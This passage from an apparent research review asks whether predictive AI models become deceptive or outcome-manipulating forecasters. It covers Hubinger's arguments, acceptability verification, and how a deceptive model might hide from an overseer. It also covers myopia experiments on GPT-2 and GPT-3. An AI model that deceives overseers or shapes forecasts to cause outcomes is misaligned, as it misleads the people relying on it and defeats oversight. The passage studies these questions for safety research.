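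A deceptive model doesn't have to store that restriction, because it can work out which forecasts serve its purposes as needed. But it does need its own "camera" to track whatever it wants. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect the outcome to depend mainly on which camera is simpler, and suggest that developers collect data as straightforwardly as possible. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a model's probability. If the honest camera takes ten more bits than a paperclip counter, that difference alone makes the honest model about a thousand times less likely. Nobody knows the real numbers, or whether training penalises complexity in anything like this way.

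They add that pre-training doesn't directly reward any long-term aim. But a model has to predict people, who plan for the long term, so it will probably contain machinery for planning. Further training could repurpose that machinery, especially if the training rewards the model for the effects of its outputs.

Other writers on AI alignment argue that a sufficiently general predictor will tend to become a consequentialist, a system that considers all its options and picks whatever best serves its objective. On this view, a predictor acquires general abilities only because they improve its predictions. It already makes many small internal decisions, such as which inputs to examine and which computations to run, and training has shaped all of them to serve accuracy. Once it can influence what it predicts, it would naturally use that ability to serve accuracy too.

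Critics of this argument answer that ordinary training holds the data fixed, so it changes the model to fit the outcomes that occurred and never rewards the model for making outcomes easier to fit. Training would also have to produce imperfect consequentialists before it produced a perfect one. Suppose a forecaster publishes 0.95 when it thinks its report will reach depositors, but sometimes mistakes a sealed training case for a published one. Each mistake raises its expected loss from 0.611 to 2.11. Even a 1% error rate raises its average loss by about 0.015, and training will push against whatever caused the error.

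The reply is that training might remove the error by making the forecaster better at recognising published cases, without changing its aim. That is possible, but the critics reasonably respond that a model which predicts well in training and then crashes as soon as people use it would also have a perfect training record. Nobody expects training to produce such a model. The argument for consequentialism seems to show only that a good training record can't rule out a consequentialist, not that training favours one.

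The answer may also change after pre-training. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies turning a predictor into an agent by asking it what a successful agent would do. In one example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses.

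Suppose the predictor has learned from players who choose at random. One in eight plays three diamonds and wins, while half start with a heart and half of those win. Only a third of winners therefore started with a diamond. When the predictor imitates a winner, it starts with a heart two times out of three, although it would always finish a run of diamonds correctly if it began one. It makes this mistake because most players in its data who start with a diamond lose through their later choices.

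Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining such a predictor on its own play leads, in the limit, to the best strategy. In the card game, if each round imitates the winners of the last, the chance of starting with a diamond goes from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. They found the same tendency when they trained small networks on simple games. So a model that shows little sign of pursuing a goal after pre-training may behave much more like a goal-directed agent after training on its own outputs, even though the loss is still prediction. We would have to repeat the bank test after each stage of this training.

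Their work also suggests another explanation for alarming forecasts. A predictor trained on experts with private information learns that an expert's words are evidence of what the expert knows. When it writes such words itself, it may treat them as evidence too. If a language model happens to begin its analysis with a gloomy sentence about a bank, it may then report 0.95 because a real analyst who wrote that sentence would have had private information about the bank. The model should make this mistake just as often when the report is sealed, so comparing sealed and unsealed reports would distinguish the mistake from an attempt to cause a run.

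### Looking for an objective inside the network

Since behaviour doesn't determine type, Xu and Hubinger doubt that developers can train for a type by rewarding behaviour. From the outside, rewarding an agent for using a decision function that people approve of looks the same as rewarding it for creating situations in which people approve of its actions. They suggest rewarding the mechanism directly, for instance by rewarding an agent for reasoning about decision functions instead of individual actions. That would require much better tools for interpreting neural networks.

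Around 2020, Hubinger worked on a plan of this kind called acceptability verification. An overseer checks throughout training for a property that rules out deception, instead of looking for deception itself, which a deceptive model would try to hide. The leading candidate was myopia, on the grounds that a model has no reason to deceive anyone now unless it cares about what happens later.

For a model $M$, let $S(M)$ mean that the model isn't deceptive, $A(M)$ that it really has the chosen property, and $O(M)$ that the overseer judges that it does. The plan needs

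$$A(M) \Rightarrow S(M) \qquad \text{and} \qquad S(M) \wedge O(M) \Rightarrow A(M).$$

The left-hand condition requires that the property be enough to rule out deception. The right-hand condition requires the overseer to be correct about models that aren't trying to fool it. Neither guarantees that the overseer will be correct about a model that is already deceptive, so training must also avoid such models altogether. It must start with a safe model, and every path towards deception must first pass through models that lack the property but aren't yet deceptive. The overseer must notice these models, and the resulting correction must return training to a safe model.

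If training does produce a deceptive model that the overseer can detect, penalising the deception may only make it harder to detect. To the overseer, the problem would then appear to have gone away.

Myopia is also the wrong property to check for in the bank case, because a myopic forecaster can still publish 0.95 to lower its present loss. An honest overseer with perfect tools who checked for myopia would approve this forecaster. To exclude it, the overseer would have to verify consequence-blindness instead.

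In the bank example, we can look for representations of what depositors would do after each of several reports, since a loss minimiser must have these in some form and use them to choose its report. Suppose we could find the part of the network that represents the reaction to an alarming report and edit it so that the network predicts depositors will stay calm. If the forecaster then published 0.20 instead of 0.95, we would have evidence that this representation affects its report, although a truthful reporter might respond in the same way. If the edit instead just made the outcome of that report harder to predict, only the loss minimiser should have a reason to switch.

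Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognisable form inside a network. Different networks may pursue the same goal by very different means, and one network may contain several. A goal may also depend partly on facts outside the system. For example, a mouse could be looking for cheese while representing only something yellow. They also cite research on mice whose brains encode progress through a task rather than the goal itself. Similarly, a forecaster could reliably achieve a low loss without representing loss anywhere.

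Rajcic and Søgaard support this with a small experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. When there were enough networks for a meaningful result, neither kind of classifier did better than chance. They conclude that the goals weren't directly encoded.

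This conclusion seems too strong, because the failure of one probe on raw weights is limited evidence against inspection in general. They concede that the fault could lie in the kind of classifier they used, and raw weights are a difficult place to look. Sen Sharma and colleagues had more success when they searched a language model's activity for its next sub-task, though that was a short-lived goal from the prompt, not a lasting aim.

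### Recovering a world model does not recover the goal

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that anyone with access to a sufficiently capable agent's policy can extract a model of the agent's environment from it. One might hope to extract the objective in the same way.

The theorem concerns agents that receive a goal and then act on it. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times that of the best possible agent. If the true probability of some transition in the environment is $P$, the extracted estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

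$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.20 and an optimal agent that can handle goals of 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.057.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. A capable agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. For example, we might ask it to make an event happen either at most $k$ times in a hundred attempts or more than $k$ times. We can roughly estimate the event's probability from the value of $k$ at which the agent switches goals. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues found that the average error of these estimates shrank as agents learned to pursue longer goals, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumptions.

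But this procedure works only because the experimenter chooses the goal. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems, each of which derives one of the environment, the goal and the policy from the other two. Planning finds a policy from the environment and the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from the environment and a policy. Their theorem recovers the environment from the goal and a policy. We know a trained predictor's policy, at least in principle, but we are trying to find its goal.

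The policy alone does not determine the objective, because different combinations of beliefs and objectives can produce the same policy. A published report of 0.95 could come from a loss minimiser that expects depositors to panic, or from an honest forecaster that ignores depositors and mistakenly believes the bank will almost certainly fail. The sealed question helps distinguish them, because both have a reason to answer it honestly and the mistaken forecaster would give 0.95 again. According to Richens and colleagues, inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a reward only from optimal behaviour in several environments, which is consistent with the need to test the predictor on more than one kind of bank.

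They also prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate goals, its policy may reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. Unlike the actions in their theorem, a forecaster's report contains a probability, but we can read it as a belief only if we already know that the forecaster is trying to report its beliefs. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

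### Experiments on language models

Researchers have tested whether language models give up accuracy now to make later predictions easier, and the answer depends on what counts as giving up accuracy. When a language model processes a word, it stores intermediate results that it can use when processing later words. Training rewards the model for making these results useful later, which could use up capacity that would have improved the current prediction.

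*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) measures this effect in GPT-2, a small model by current standards. An ordinary GPT-2 had a log loss of 3.28. A myopic version, which did not prepare for later tokens, had a loss of 3.40, doing better than the ordinary model at the start of a text but soon falling behind. A third version used a separate model's stored results about earlier text, so its own computation could all go toward predicting the next token. Its loss was 3.26. Preparing for later tokens therefore added about 0.02 to the ordinary model's loss by weakening its immediate predictions, while the benefit to later predictions lowered the loss by about 0.12.

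This is like a forecaster who spends part of Monday making notes for Tuesday, and so does slightly less careful work on Monday's forecast. That forecaster isn't choosing Monday's number to change what happens on Tuesday, which is the behaviour that worries us in the bank forecaster. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes the same distinction. Pre-training encourages a model to trade some accuracy on the next token for accuracy later in the text, but not to consider what its predictions cause.

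In a 2022 experiment, Murphy and Megan looked for models that choose a token because of what would follow it. They asked models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family to pick one of two answers at random, where answer A might be an abusive rant and answer B an offer to help. They compared the probabilities of the letters "A" and "B", which are harmless in themselves. They used 1,088 such prompts, in varying orders, and 1,122 control prompts in which both answers were toxic or both were helpful.

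The four models that had only been pre-trained showed almost no preference. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, clearly avoided the letter of the toxic answer. Murphy and Megan first took this as a sign that the models were looking ahead to the text they would have to write. They later realised that a model could avoid the letter without looking ahead, because the letter stood next to offensive words in the prompt. They also warn that their error estimates are probably too small, since they built all the prompts from about 32 sets of answers and 25 templates.

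They proposed a better test that compares prompts requiring only a letter with prompts requiring the model to repeat the whole answer. If a model avoids the toxic option more strongly when it will have to write that option out, it is probably looking ahead.

For models that have only been pre-trained, Murphy and Megan suggest a test using text that is unusually easy to predict. Suppose a word appears 10,000 times in the training data, and once it is followed by a strange symbol and then a long string of the letter "a". A model that predicts only the next token should give the symbol a probability of about one in 10,000. A model whose objective included making its own future text predictable should give it a much higher probability. If the loss on ordinary text is about 3.28 per token, as it was for GPT-2, fifty letters with almost no loss would reduce the total by about 164. The test resembles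 the bank example, since a model that failed it would be making a poor forecast now to bring about an easy one later. Murphy and Megan said they would be surprised if GPT-3 failed.

The bank test requires varying whether anyone will act on the forecast, and none of these experiments does that. One could tell a model that its readers will do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. One could then repeat the questions after telling it that readers will ignore its answer. A model that chooses its forecasts to raise its score should favour simple experiments with obvious results in the first condition but not in the second.

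Such a result is hard to interpret mainly because language models imitate people. A model might name a simple experiment because it is predicting a cautious scientist who knows that colleagues will follow the advice. Researchers have considered two ways around this. One is to set the test in a situation so unlike the training text, perhaps in an invented language, that the model has nobody to imitate. The other is to fine-tune the model briefly on a game like the one Krueger and colleagues used, rewarding it only for the present step, and see whether it still gives up immediate reward for later reward. A capable model may have read about that game during training, so the experimenters would probably have to disguise it.
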